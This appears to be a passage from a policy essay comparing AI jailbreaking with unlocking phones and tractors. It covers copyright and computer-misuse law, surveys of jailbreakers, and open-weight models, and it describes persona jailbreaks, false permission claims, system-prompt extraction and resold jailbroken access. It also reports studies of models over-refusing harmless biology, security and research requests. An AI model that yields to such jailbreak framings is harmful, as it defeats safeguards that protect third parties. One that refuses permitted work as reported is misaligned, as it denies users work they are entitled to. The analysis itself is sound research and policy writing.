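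Section 1201 is a poor way to deal with the danger in any case. It forbids competent and incompetent engineers alike to break the lock, and it doesn't regulate the quality of repairs that can be done without breaking it. Regulators could instead require training or inspections, which would address the risk no matter who did the work.

### How much bypass contributed to the legal wins

People who broke locks sometimes helped to change the law. Khanifar joined the unlocking campaign because he had run an unlocking business. EFF's request for the 2010 exemption was more persuasive because so many people were already jailbreaking their phones, mostly for harmless reasons. Such evidence helps petitioners to some extent, since they have to show that a lock is getting in the way of a real use. Farmers who needed pirated software to bring in their crops also made a good news story, which probably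 helped to interest legislators in tractors.

On the other hand, some of the biggest wins didn't depend on bypass. Massachusetts got its car repair law because independent garages wanted it and voters agreed. The FTC accused Deere of giving dealers a better tool than it gave anyone else, and this would have been just as true if no farmer had ever used cracked software. Bypass may even have weakened some campaigns, because the most skilled owners, who understood the problem best, could solve it themselves and move on, though there is no good way to measure that effect.

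Phones best support the view that bypassing digital locks brings lasting influence, but even there it shaped Apple's products far more than it limited Apple's authority. Bypassing the locks on tractors kept some machines running in the years before the lawsuits succeeded, which helped the farmers concerned a great deal but no one else.

Hospitals could hardly have done the same. Few would let a technician run cracked software from an online forum on a scanner, even to save money, because they have patients to protect and could face ruinous claims if something went wrong. They need lawful access from the start, so their repair companies have spent five years defending an exemption that still doesn't require manufacturers to give them any tools.

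## Whether the comparison with phones and tractors holds for AI

The farmer with a cracked copy of Deere's software and the security engineer with a blocked question both complain that a company's software stops them from doing something harmless. But the farmer owns his tractor, while the engineer pays to send messages to somebody else's computers. This difference affects how long a bypass lasts, who bears the consequences and which laws apply. The comparison with digital locks works fairly well for an open-weight model on the user's own machine, but badly for a hosted one.

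### Owning a machine or renting a service

Owners of phones and tractors argue that they should decide what their devices do because they paid for them. Gayed calls the Section 1201 exemptions "a permission slip system for property you already paid for".

A subscriber to a hosted model doesn't own it as someone might own a phone or tractor, because she has only bought access to a service on certain conditions. She is closer to someone who streams a film than to someone who owns the DVD. When she jailbreaks the model, she also uses the developer's chips and electricity for something the developer has refused to do.

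The US Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considered an exemption for AI research. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, noted that past exemptions were meant for devices and works that people had lawfully acquired or could lawfully use. She would have had "significant reservations" about an exemption for use on other people's servers. Running AI models is expensive, and she thought the cost of unauthorised use might affect companies' ability to offer free or cheap services.

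The argument about computing costs is weak against an ordinary subscriber, whose jailbroken request probably takes about as much computing as any other. It is stronger against someone who sends thousands of automated attempts. Customers who rent a service can still have rights against the company that provides it. Tenants and telephone customers do, but they got those rights mostly from legislators and regulators rather than by breaking in.

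Someone who downloads an open-weight model is in much the same position as the farmer, even if a licence limits how they may use it. Researchers already take advantage of this. Longpre and colleagues, quoted in The Register, observed that independent testing concentrates on Meta's open models because testers can run them on their own hardware, where no company can close their accounts. No example was found of anyone hindering research on such models.

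### Whom the lock protects

Some locks protect little except a company's income. *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (2026) describes Weinberg's request that the Copyright Office renew an exemption for owners of 3D printers, which lets them break a lock to use other companies' printing materials. The printer's manufacturer may lose some sales, but nobody gets hurt. Nobody opposed the request, and in October 2026 the Office announced that it intended to renew the exemption.

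AI safeguards are harder to classify because one model enforces many rules for different reasons. Limits on virology questions and on sexual images of real people protect third parties. Anthropic's ban on using its models to build competing AI systems protects Anthropic, much as the printer lock protects the manufacturer. Comparing individual rules therefore makes more sense than comparing whole models.

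A user who gets around the ban on competing systems has a moral case similar to the printer owner's, except that she doesn't own the model. A user who gets around a block on virology is more like the truck owner who removes his emissions controls, though the worst possible result is far worse than dirty air. A single jailbreak technique may defeat both kinds of rule, whereas the printer owner's bypass only lets her use a different brand of plastic.

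The argument for a safety margin that blocks harmless questions along with dangerous ones resembles the Environmental Protection Agency's argument against the vehicle repair exemption. The Librarian of Congress granted that exemption anyway, and the Clean Air Act continued to forbid tampering with emissions controls. Allowing access and banning the harmful use was reasonable for vehicles, because one truck does limited damage and an inspector can examine it afterwards, but it would be much riskier for help with biological weapons, where one success could be a catastrophe.

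### Whether the maker can undo the bypass

The film studios could not replace their copy protection once it was broken, and an iPhone owner could keep her jailbreak by declining Apple's update. But users of a hosted model can't refuse updates, because the developer changes the model on its own computers and everyone gets the new version.

Companies' changes to their models cause problems even for researchers who are not trying to keep a jailbreak working. Academics told the Copyright Office that companies had retired models or altered them without notice during tests, and had cut off access to technical information about a model's answers.

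Jailbreakers have adapted to each new generation of models. One early jailbreak, which gave the model a new character to play, succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when it first appeared, according to *Blind Compliance*, a November 2026 paper by Acacia Ackles and Elliott Whitson. The creator of a newer set of jailbreaks says that such prompts didn't work on Claude, so he wrote more elaborate ones. He switched approaches again for Claude Opus 5.5.

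The comparison with iPhones holds for the people who find jailbreaks, since they also had to keep finding new flaws in the iPhone, but it fails for everyone who relies on them. An iPhone owner could stay on old software for years, whereas the user of a hosted model can keep using an old version only while the developer offers it. An AI company can also close a jailbreaker's account, while Apple couldn't take back a jailbroken phone.

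### What lies behind the lock

Apple's restrictions sat on top of a complete operating system. An owner who removed them could install any program that would run on the phone, and the phone stayed unrestricted until she changed it. Some AI jailbreakers talk as if there were likewise an unrestricted model beneath the safeguards.

Ackles and Whitson argue that the comparison fails, at least for persona-based jailbreaks, which give the model a character that will answer questions the model would normally refuse. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their responses, which Ackles and Whitson argue makes models seek the user's approval. A persona-based jailbreak exploits that tendency, so it relies on the developer's training rather than removing it. They also adopt the view that a language model can play many characters and has no true self beneath them. On that view, the jailbreaker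 imposes a new identity on the model rather than freeing an existing one.

The paper's evidence is a close reading of one version of a single popular suite of prompts, written mainly for Claude, which gives the model a character who is romantically attached to the user. The paper compares lines from the prompts with categories from research on coercive control, a pattern of domination in abusive relationships. It does not claim that the model suffers or judge the motives of people who use such prompts.

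The paper says that not all of its conclusions apply to other jailbreaks. This limit is important because most of the hackers whose logs Talos collected did little more than falsely tell the model they had permission to test a network, which doesn't give the model a new identity.

The best reply is that most jailbreakers want an answer and don't care whether it comes from the model's true self. The knowledge in that answer comes from the model's training, not from the character it plays. Jailbroken systems lost little accuracy in UK AISI's tests, so a jailbreak can give users something valuable even if it doesn't free a person. And if a model has no true self, the assistant that refuses is also a character, which the developer chose. The argument that models have no true self is a good objection to describing jailbreaking as liberation, but it leaves open whether the developer or the user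 should choose the character.

The comparison with a phone fits classifiers better than trained refusals. A classifier is a separate program from the finished model it protects, and the developer may already provide that model to other customers with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos. A user who gets past Fable's classifiers therefore reaches a model that already exists. When a refusal is trained into the model itself, the user has no untouched version to uncover. In both cases, she usually has to repeat the jailbreak in her next conversation.

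### The request to exempt AI research

American law might have treated AI safeguards like any other digital lock. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked the Copyright Office for an exemption that would let people bypass access controls on generative AI models, solely to research bias.

Larger groups then broadened the idea. The Hacking Policy Council (HPC), which campaigns for legal protection for security research, and a group of academics wanted it to cover research on whether AI is trustworthy, including tests of whether a model discriminates, copies protected images or produces synthetic child abuse material. An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but they feared it wouldn't protect this work, since a racist answer is not obviously a security flaw. In a joint letter in August, HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) asked for clear protection equal to what security researchers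 have.

The opponents listed in the Register's report were a trade group for app developers, the bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption, and entertainment industry groups. None was a leading AI developer. The DVD and Blu-ray bodies worried that, because manufacturers were building AI into disc players and televisions, an exemption for AI might also let people break the locks on films.

Government agencies were more sympathetic. NTIA's *Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) supported an exemption and improved on HPC's wording. HPC had proposed to cover only tests on lawfully acquired devices or tests that the system's operator had authorised. This would not have covered a researcher testing ChatGPT against OpenAI's wishes, so NTIA dropped the condition.

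The Justice Department's computer crime section sent a letter stressing the value of research on whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy. Karpan (2024), in *Clarify DMCA Carveout For AI Research, DOJ Says*, reported that the department was showing "some support" for the proposal. This was a helpful signal from the office that prosecutes hackers, though the office did not promise not to prosecute anyone.

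### Why the Register refused

The Register recommended against the exemption in October 2024. She accepted that the research was valuable and thought it probably didn't infringe copyright. But petitioners have to show that Section 1201 is preventing the research, and she found that it wasn't.

Researchers had complained of suspended accounts, limits on how many requests they could send, and models that changed without notice. She concluded that these problems came from the companies' control of closed online services. A researcher with an exemption could still lose an account. The petitioners' own evidence supported this. They cited Longpre and colleagues, who had written that legal protection alone doesn't prevent suspensions.

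She also doubted that the usual ways of testing AI models count as circumvention. She considered each of the three barriers the petitioners had described.

An account login controls access to a service, and a researcher who hacked the login system could violate Section 1201. But the petitioners described people who logged in with valid details and then broke the terms, or who opened a new account after a ban. Most district courts that had considered the question had held that using valid login details isn't circumvention, even without permission.

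Limits on the number of requests were even less like a digital lock, which a person gets past by supplying something, such as a password. Researchers who slow down their requests to stay within a limit are arguably complying with it.

The third barrier was the safeguards, meaning filters, hidden instructions and training to refuse. The Register thought they probably didn't control access in the legal sense, because users can make an almost endless variety of ordinary requests without any key. The system also appears to process a jailbreak prompt just as it processes any other text. She distinguished this from jailbreaking a phone, where the owner gains access to the operating system and can install programs that the phone would otherwise block. It wasn't clear to her that users of an online service ever gain access to the model, or that copyright protects models.

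Further training can also weaken a model's refusals. The Register doubted that this was circumvention either, partly because users sometimes weaken the refusals by accident when they train a model for a harmless purpose. That makes it hard to describe the refusals as an effective lock.

NTIA agreed with most of this but disagreed about system prompts, the hidden instructions given to a model. It thought that a researcher circumvents a lock if she uses a jailbreak to extract these instructions from a model trained to keep them secret. The Register thought that unlikely, based on the evidence available to her. NTIA has a point, because the instructions already exist as text behind the barrier, so extracting them is more like decrypting a document than getting a model to write something new. Pliny's published collection of system prompts may therefore be legally riskier than Pliny's other work.

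The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the Register's reasoning "actually good news" for researchers. She had warned that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that everyone outside it was breaking the law. IPWatchdog quoted Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, as saying that the refusal was not a judgement on the policy behind the research.

The Register of Copyrights was giving an opinion on a thin record and used words such as "unlikely" throughout, and a court could disagree with her. If she is right, AI jailbreakers start with more freedom under Section 1201 than phone owners had before 2010. The ban on tools, which has caused farmers trouble, uses the same definitions, so on her reading it probably doesn't stop anyone from publishing a jailbreak prompt. But even if the law favours AI users, they may lose their accounts, whereas phone owners with an exemption still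 had their phones.

### Terms of use and account bans

The main restraint on AI jailbreakers is the contract they accept when they open an account. The Hacking Policy Council told the Copyright Office that AI companies' terms may forbid users from bypassing safety mechanisms. A company could in theory sue a user who does so, but it would struggle to show much loss from a single harmless jailbreak, so it is far more likely to close the account.

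Companies can ban a user without going to court or proving anything. HPC described blanket bans on a user's email address, IP address and credit card, and said that researchers feared being suspended with no chance to appeal. For someone whose job depends on the best models, a ban may be a more serious threat than a lawsuit they will probably never face.

Account bans have affected research unevenly. *Masterkey*, a 2024 study of chatbot jailbreaks by Gelei Deng and colleagues, left Baidu's Ernie out of its main tests, partly because repeated failed attempts got the researchers' accounts suspended. The study did not report any trouble testing OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard. The Register took this as evidence that bans can obstruct research, but not that Section 1201 had deterred anyone.

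The best-known case involved the image generator Midjourney. In January 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Reid Southen, an artist who works in film, published an article in *IEEE Spectrum* about AI systems that produce images very close to existing copyrighted ones. They said that Midjourney banned Southen after he first reported his results, then banned the two more accounts he opened to finish the project and kept his subscription fees.

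Midjourney also changed its terms to tell users not to "try to violate" other people's intellectual property, and threatened them with a permanent ban or legal action. This rule would have forbidden Southen's test, which was meant to show that the service could infringe copyright. Such a rule also has a legitimate purpose, since some users presumably do want pirated images. But it lets a company stop people from collecting evidence against it, and the company decides who has broken the rule.

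The Register did not find the case a persuasive argument for an exemption, because Southen had completed his project and Midjourney had apparently never threatened him under Section 1201. She also noted that Longpre and colleagues, who included Southen, cited nothing to support their claim that such suspensions can quickly cost hundreds of dollars. She was right about the law, but the case is still good evidence about power, because Southen's work was in the public interest and he could continue it only by returning to a service that repeatedly suspended him.

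### Computer misuse law

A jailbreaker also has to think about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. Breaking this law, unlike breaking a contract, can lead to prison, and companies can also sue under it.

An ordinary subscriber probably doesn't break this law just by asking for something forbidden. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who was paid to search an official database had not exceeded his access under the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even if his purpose was improper. By the same reasoning, a user who is entitled to send requests to a model doesn't exceed their access by sending one that violates the terms.

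But the Court left open whether the limits on a person's access must be technical or can also come from a contract or policy. A developer could argue that a classifier is a technical limit, and that a user who gets past it has entered a part of the system that was closed to her. The Register's counterargument is that the user has only typed text into a box meant for text. No court appears to have settled this for AI models.

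Someone who comes back after a ban is in a weaker legal position. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures, a company that gathered data from Facebook with users' permission, had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing after Facebook told it in writing to stop. The Register of Copyrights thought that opening a new account after a ban was outside Section 1201, but it could still violate computer misuse law. Southen's new accounts, which counted against the need for an exemption, might therefore have put him at legal risk.

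In its lawsuit against Storm-2139, Microsoft invoked both the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, but it accused the group of gaining access with customers' stolen credentials. That is a much easier case to make than one against a paying subscriber who words a request cleverly, so the lawsuit is weak evidence of how those laws would apply to the subscriber.

Prosecutors have some discretion too, and since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind companies, and, as with the security exemption in Section 1201, a test for racial bias may not count as security research. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for people who find and report security flaws, advised readers in August to look for a definition of "authorized" access in government procedures due that October. It said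 courts would probably cite any such definition when they next interpreted the Act.

### What a safe harbor would add

The safe harbor that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 deals with these problems more directly than an exemption could. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting it. HPC and the academics cited the number of signatories to the Copyright Office as evidence that the concern was widespread and that researchers were likely holding back.

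For a hosted model, the proposal's protection against account bans matters more than its protection against lawsuits, because suspension is the punishment researchers are most likely to face. Protection against bans would have helped Southen, but the exemption would not have.

A company would have to decide who is acting in good faith, and the hackers in the Talos logs show how easily a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Independent reviewers could check researchers' plans in advance, which would also prevent a company from protecting only the people it likes. That would take time and exclude some hobbyists. A company could also withdraw a voluntary promise when the findings become embarrassing, so a legal duty would be more dependable. The Register suggested that Congress might wish to act on AI research.

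Even a generous safe harbor would protect testers but not ordinary users. The security engineer with a suspicious program on her server isn't studying the model, so she would still need the developer's permission to get her answer. She would benefit only indirectly, if researchers showed that the model was refusing too many people like her and the developer responded.

### The rulemaking now under way

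The Register had invited AI researchers to try again in the next round if they could show that Section 1201 was hindering them. That round is under way and will produce exemptions lasting from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions. In its notice of 28 October 2026, it sorted the proposals it still has to consider into ten classes.

Gayed lists six of the ten proposals. They concern captions, disc playback, smart televisions, repair and, in two cases, video games. The television proposal would let owners jailbreak their sets to remove software that recognises what they are watching. None of the six is about jailbreaking AI models or testing their safeguards. Gayed doesn't say what the other four cover, so one of them could concern AI.

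AI comes up in the part of the notice about renewals. Exemptions let academic researchers at nonprofit institutions break locks on books and films to analyse large numbers of them by computer. The Office confirmed that this includes compiling data sets to train AI models, which publishers had wanted to restrict. The ruling helps some people who build AI, but not people who want to get round a developer's limits on a finished model.

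The Office also intends to renew the exemption for good-faith security research in its current form. In 2024 NTIA asked the Register to interpret that exemption as covering at least some tests for biased or infringing output, and she declined. Renewing it unchanged would leave those tests outside the exemption, though they are probably lawful under Section 1201 anyway.

The deadline for new petitions was 24 August 2026. If none of the ten classes covers AI research, its supporters will probably have to wait for the round that ends in 2030. They would also need the kind of evidence the Register found missing in 2024, such as a specific project that someone abandoned because they feared Section 1201 rather than losing an account.

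## Who jailbreaks AI models and what they use them for

The researchers who asked for an exemption in 2024 had too little evidence of the difficulties they faced, and the wider debate about jailbreaking also lacks evidence. Supporters tend to picture a curious hobbyist or a professional whom a model has refused to help, while opponents tend to picture a data thief. All of these people exist, but nobody knows how many there are of each. Most of the jailbreakers whom researchers have reached were curious, amusing themselves or looking for specific information. But many of the studies are old, and their methods would have missed most serious criminals.

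### How many ordinary users try

The best survey, Grosse and Ebert's *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), screened 3,270 UK adults who closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. It then questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About 28% said they had tried to make it produce something it had deliberately refused, and half of those had tried several times. Most users had never been refused, but about two thirds of those who had been refused tried to get round it.

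The survey offered three reasons for jailbreaking: entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and seeking specific information. People could choose more than one, and between 120 and 129 people chose each. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene. Women made up 42% of the regular users but 26% of the jailbreakers.

These figures show that wanting to get round a refusal is common, but not that people succeed. They would include someone who only rephrased a question. The reasons people gave also reveal little about harm, because a worried parent and a poisoner could both be seeking specific information about a toxic plant. The survey dates from June and July 2024, when chatbots had different safeguards. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would be a better name for most of what they found.

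Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 people from varied backgrounds to write jailbreaks, and even inexperienced participants often succeeded. This suggests that ordinary users could jailbreak models around 2024, but the study is weak evidence about the best-defended models of 2026.

### The people who write jailbreaks

The first detailed interviews with jailbreakers date from December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on these interviews with 28 people, including professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. They were motivated mainly by curiosity and fun, and to some extent by concern about the harm these models might do. Fortune (2023) described a similar mix of anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and academics. Alex Albert,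 who ran a website that collected jailbreaks, told the magazine that getting a model to give an answer it would normally block was like unlocking the next level of a video game.

Inie and colleagues defined the activity as "non-malicious", but their method made that conclusion likely. They approached the most active people in public discussions and asked them to suggest others. A fraudster would probably not have posted his work under a recognisable name or demonstrated it on a recorded video call.

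*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports newer interviews with a more professional group, people who study attacks on models. They said they wanted to fill technical gaps or make models safer, or that their organisations had influenced them. Many had become interested after seeing ordinary users get round safeguards and post the conversations online. Hobbyists may have different motives from these researchers.

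*Do Anything Now* (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and existing datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites 23 days later on average. Towards the end of the period, some people were offering a jailbreak and a model together as a service.

Such collections are poor evidence of what people use jailbreaks for, because a typical jailbreak prompt is a reusable introduction to which each user privately adds their own question. Yu and colleagues collected 448 jailbreak prompts but tested them with 161 harmful questions they had written themselves, using OpenAI's policies as a guide. Their results therefore show what the prompts could do, but not what anyone had used them for.

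A few people write the jailbreaks that many others read. *Blind Compliance* reports that a Reddit forum about jailbreaking Claude has 37,000 visitors and 148 contributions a week, or about 250 visitors for each contribution. The post advertising one of its most popular jailbreaks showed Claude producing malicious code, instructions for making drugs and weapons, and pornography about public figures. These examples demonstrated the jailbreak's range, and visitors may want only some of it. The jailbreak has Claude play a writer of erotica, which may better indicate what many of them want.

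### What people ask for in real conversations

Chat logs should be better evidence, because they include the user's actual question. The largest study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), combined 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets, including two from hacking conventions. It labelled 36,288 (1.6%) as successful jailbreaks and 73,941 (3.3%) as failed ones.

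They did this with software that scores how toxic a text is. If the user's messages and the model's answers both scored above a threshold, the conversation counted as a successful jailbreak, whatever the user had intended. If only the user's messages did, it counted as a failed attempt. This method counts swearing at a chatbot as an attempted jailbreak but misses a user who politely tricks it into writing malicious code. The percentages are therefore closer to a measure of offensive language than of jailbreaking.

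Creo and colleagues also found that the conversations they called jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary ones, even in communities that specialise in breaking models. They conclude that human jailbreakers have reached a practical limit. The finding fits the evidence that beginners could succeed, but their definition of a jailbreak probably exaggerates it by including rudeness, which takes no ingenuity.

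*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people use ChatGPT to write stories, found that erotic, explicit and toxic material was still prevalent in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, after several rounds of cleaning. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that AI companies' recent reports on how people use their products don't mention erotic content, though they may have put it in a broader category. Sexual fiction may well be one of the most common reasons to jailbreak, but neither study establishes this, because models answer some erotic requests without a jailbreak and nobody knows how well WildChat's anonymous users represent other users.

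Sexual roleplay seems less prominent in public discussion. *Me and My Bot* (2026) examined Reddit forums about AI companions and found that it was the main topic of less than 8% of the posts about relationships, while companionship and romance were each about six times as common. People may be more reserved in public than with a chatbot, so this probably understates private use. According to the study, many users felt a real loss when the companion app Replika removed its erotic features, and the company reversed its decision in response. As with Fable 5's hidden rule, users influenced the developer by objecting openly.

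Developers hold the most useful logs, so outsiders can study them only with the developer's help. In a pilot project, Anthropic arranged for researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to analyse about 250,000 conversations each from April and May 2026. Researchers could use data like this to learn how often people jailbreak a current model and what they do next. But the pilot left out business customers and anyone who connects their own software to Claude, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed each plan before it went ahead.

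### Who is missing from the evidence

Most people who publish jailbreaks enjoy doing so, but other jailbreakers keep theirs private. *Do Anything Now* describes one group of jailbreaks that took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and suggests that their users may have withheld them on purpose.

Some criminals, like the customers of EvilTokens, pay for a jailbreak they never see. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) reported that a subscription service called Kriminal was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. Its customers would not appear in any collection of prompts. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) described another service, Luciferus, which its seller offers as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Some misuse needs no special tool, as Hussain found when ChatGPT helped with most of her plain requests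 about surveillance.

Developers' threat reports leave out harmless jailbreaks and offenders who escaped notice. In its September report, Anthropic (2026) covers groups that it "observed to be abusing AI" between December 2025 and August 2026. Surveys also have trouble identifying offenders, because few people will admit to fraud in a questionnaire like Grosse and Ebert's, which paid 75 pence.

Jailbreakers look harmless in interviews but dangerous in threat reports, and averaging the two would not show what proportion are dangerous. A better study would randomly sample recent conversations and have independent reviewers identify the jailbreaks and judge what each user was trying to do. Judging intent would still be difficult because people lie to chatbots about their purposes.

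### How often models refuse harmless requests

Few people seem to have a legitimate reason to jailbreak a model for everyday requests, judging roughly by how often models refuse requests they should answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), released with the open-weight model Beam, tested three open-weight models on 100,000 real English prompts from WildChat. The models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of them, and some of those refusals may have been justified.

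Models also rarely refuse ordinary medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused none in English but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, so speakers of less common languages may get worse service. These rates don't count vague or overcautious answers, and they don't apply to models with stricter classifiers, such as Fable 5 in its first two months.

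Biologists have much more reason to complain about refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on protein design, which researchers use to develop drugs. Each task had three versions that differed mainly in the protein. The harmless version used a human protein with no known security risk, and the others used proteins from increasingly dangerous organisms or toxins. The models refused 20% of the harmless requests overall, but the rate varied widely between models. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Three other Claude models refused about a third, and the remaining 13 models refused 6% or less.

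Claude's refusals of harmless requests more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Both versions refused every request in the most dangerous group, so the test showed no benefit from the extra strictness. It may have helped against jailbreaks, which the test did not include. Grok 4.20 refused only 3% of the harmless requests, but it refused every request in a separate set that any safe model should reject. A model that refuses plainly stated dangerous requests can still be easy to jailbreak, as FAR.AI found with a later Grok model.

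Security workers run into refusals because they have to discuss attacks to stop them. In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, the 2024 models refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software and 18.9% of those about responding to an intrusion, but none about reading system logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The rate rose to 50% when students used such words and also claimed to have permission. The study counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals.

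Researchers who study violence can have similar trouble. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used language models to find themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. On average, the models refused 44% of the requests, although the prompts identified the work as research. The refusals were often for graphic content in the survivors' accounts, but strong language and African American English also triggered them. Researchers who accept these refusals may leave out the survivors with the worst experiences.

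Distress can also keep people from getting an answer. *EmoRSS* (2026) tested two small models on 128 harmless requests that people had phrased emotionally. Llama 3.1 8B gave a proper answer to 98 of them and Qwen3 8B to 110. The leading chatbots use other models, which may fail less often. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which studied refusals in conversations about mental health, warns that a badly handled refusal can add to a person's distress or make it harder for them to find care. Refusal rates don't measure how much harm each refusal does.

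A patient who needs help from a robot can't realistically jailbreak it when it refuses a harmless instruction. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for such a robot. On average, the models refused 11.9% of them, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

Comparable figures for fiction writers are harder to find. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a paper on writing with AI, investigates problems including softened emotion, unwanted moral lessons and repeated refusals. A writer may find a toned-down murder scene as useless as a refusal, but most of these tests would count it as an answer.

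The burden therefore falls mainly on people whose honest work looks dangerous or offensive. They have good reason to want a way around refusals, but a jailbreak is often not the easiest one. Most of the models in the protein study refused very few harmless requests, so a biologist could usually switch to another model. Demand for jailbreaks is strongest when only the strictest model is good enough for the job.

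### An example with invented figures

Suppose people carry out one million jailbreaks in a year, and 99.9% of them are harmless. Each harmless one is worth $5 to the user, perhaps because it saves a few minutes. The other 1,000 each do $2,000 of damage. All these figures are invented, and no study provides real ones.

The benefit is then just under $5 million and the harm is $2 million, so jailbreaking leaves people about $3 million better off overall. Suppose that one of the 1,000 harmful jailbreaks helps somebody shut down a hospital network, and causes $50 million of harm instead of $2,000. The total harm rises to about $52 million, and the gain of $3 million becomes a loss of $47 million, even though the number of harmless jailbreaks hasn't changed.

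Jailbreaking can therefore be harmful on balance even if most uses are harmless. Evidence that nearly all jailbreakers mean well is not enough to show that jailbreaking does more good than harm. A list of crimes is not enough to show the reverse, because the small benefits to everyone else might outweigh the harm. With these figures, a 6% chance of the disaster each year would be enough to cancel the expected gain.

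The example also shows why better surveys might not settle the argument. A researcher who examined 1,000 of the million jailbreaks at random would expect to find one harmful case, and would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none. The sample would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of including the $50 million case, which decides whether the total is positive or negative.

A fair calculation would also leave out damage the attacker could have done without the jailbreak and benefits harmless users could have got by rephrasing their questions or trying another chatbot.

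It would be more useful to do separate calculations for different kinds of request than one for all jailbreaks. A jailbreak that produces gory fiction has almost no chance of costing anyone $50 million, but one that helps with a biological weapon could cost far more. The case for strict safeguards is therefore much stronger for weapons than for fiction, even if nearly everyone who asks about either is harmless.

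## How open-weight models change what users can do without permission

If a model blocks a biologist's request and she switches to a less strict open-weight model, she can download it and keep it, whatever its developer later decides. But many users lack the money or skill to do this, and criminals can do it too.

### Why a downloaded copy lasts

Downloading a model gives users lasting power, which most jailbreaks of hosted models don't, because the developer can't patch, monitor or take back the downloaded copy. The files for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, come to about 1.4 terabytes and would fit on one large hard drive. As Forkast pointed out, people can copy them to other sites and run them on machines with no internet connection. Moonshot can take down its own copy, but that wouldn't remove the others.

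People can also remove the safeguards that developers train into such models, but with Kimi K3 they may not need to. The Decoder reports that when British and American government institutes tested the model together, its safeguards didn't block requests to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or carry out cyber attacks. A user who gets this help hasn't really jailbroken the model, because its developer, Moonshot, did little to prevent it. Much of the power that users get from open weights is therefore power the developer chose to give them by releasing the model.

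Developers still attach licences to these models. Kimi K3's licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, but TechInformed reported that companies using it internally don't need one. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026 with an acceptable use policy. A business with a legal department will probably respect such terms, but a fraudster running the model at home will not, and Amazon is unlikely to find out.

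A user who downloads an open-weight model can keep her copy, but she has to wait for a developer to release a better one and has no right to the next version. She can change how her copy behaves, but she may not know why it behaves as it does, because she can't see everything that went into it. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguished open weights from open source, which includes the training data and code that others would need to reproduce or study a model. None of the 16 notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full information about training data that the stricter definition requires.

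### Arguments for and against releasing the weights

Supporters of open weights mostly want to avoid depending on a few companies. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases on phones with no signal. Neither group could have rented the service it needed from a large developer. A company that runs its own copy of a model can also keep working if a developer or a government withdraws a hosted model.

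Privacy is another reason to use open-weight models, because a hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also mentions the ability to audit and modify a model. Researchers value this because they can examine the model's inner workings as well as its answers.

Open weights also increase competition. Any firm with enough hardware can sell access to the same model, so no single firm can easily charge much more than the service costs to run. Some supporters of open models suspect that the leading companies warn about them because of this competition. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* accuses a few of those companies of telling a story in which open models are dangerous and their own guarded models protect the public. The suspicion is reasonable, but companies that release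 weights have commercial motives too. Amazon, for example, hopes to sell computing to people who use Ergo.

The critics' main argument is that a release is irreversible. A company that is unsure about a model can keep it hosted for six months before releasing the weights, but it can't take them back afterwards. Critics think this favours waiting, especially when the people at risk had no say in the decision.

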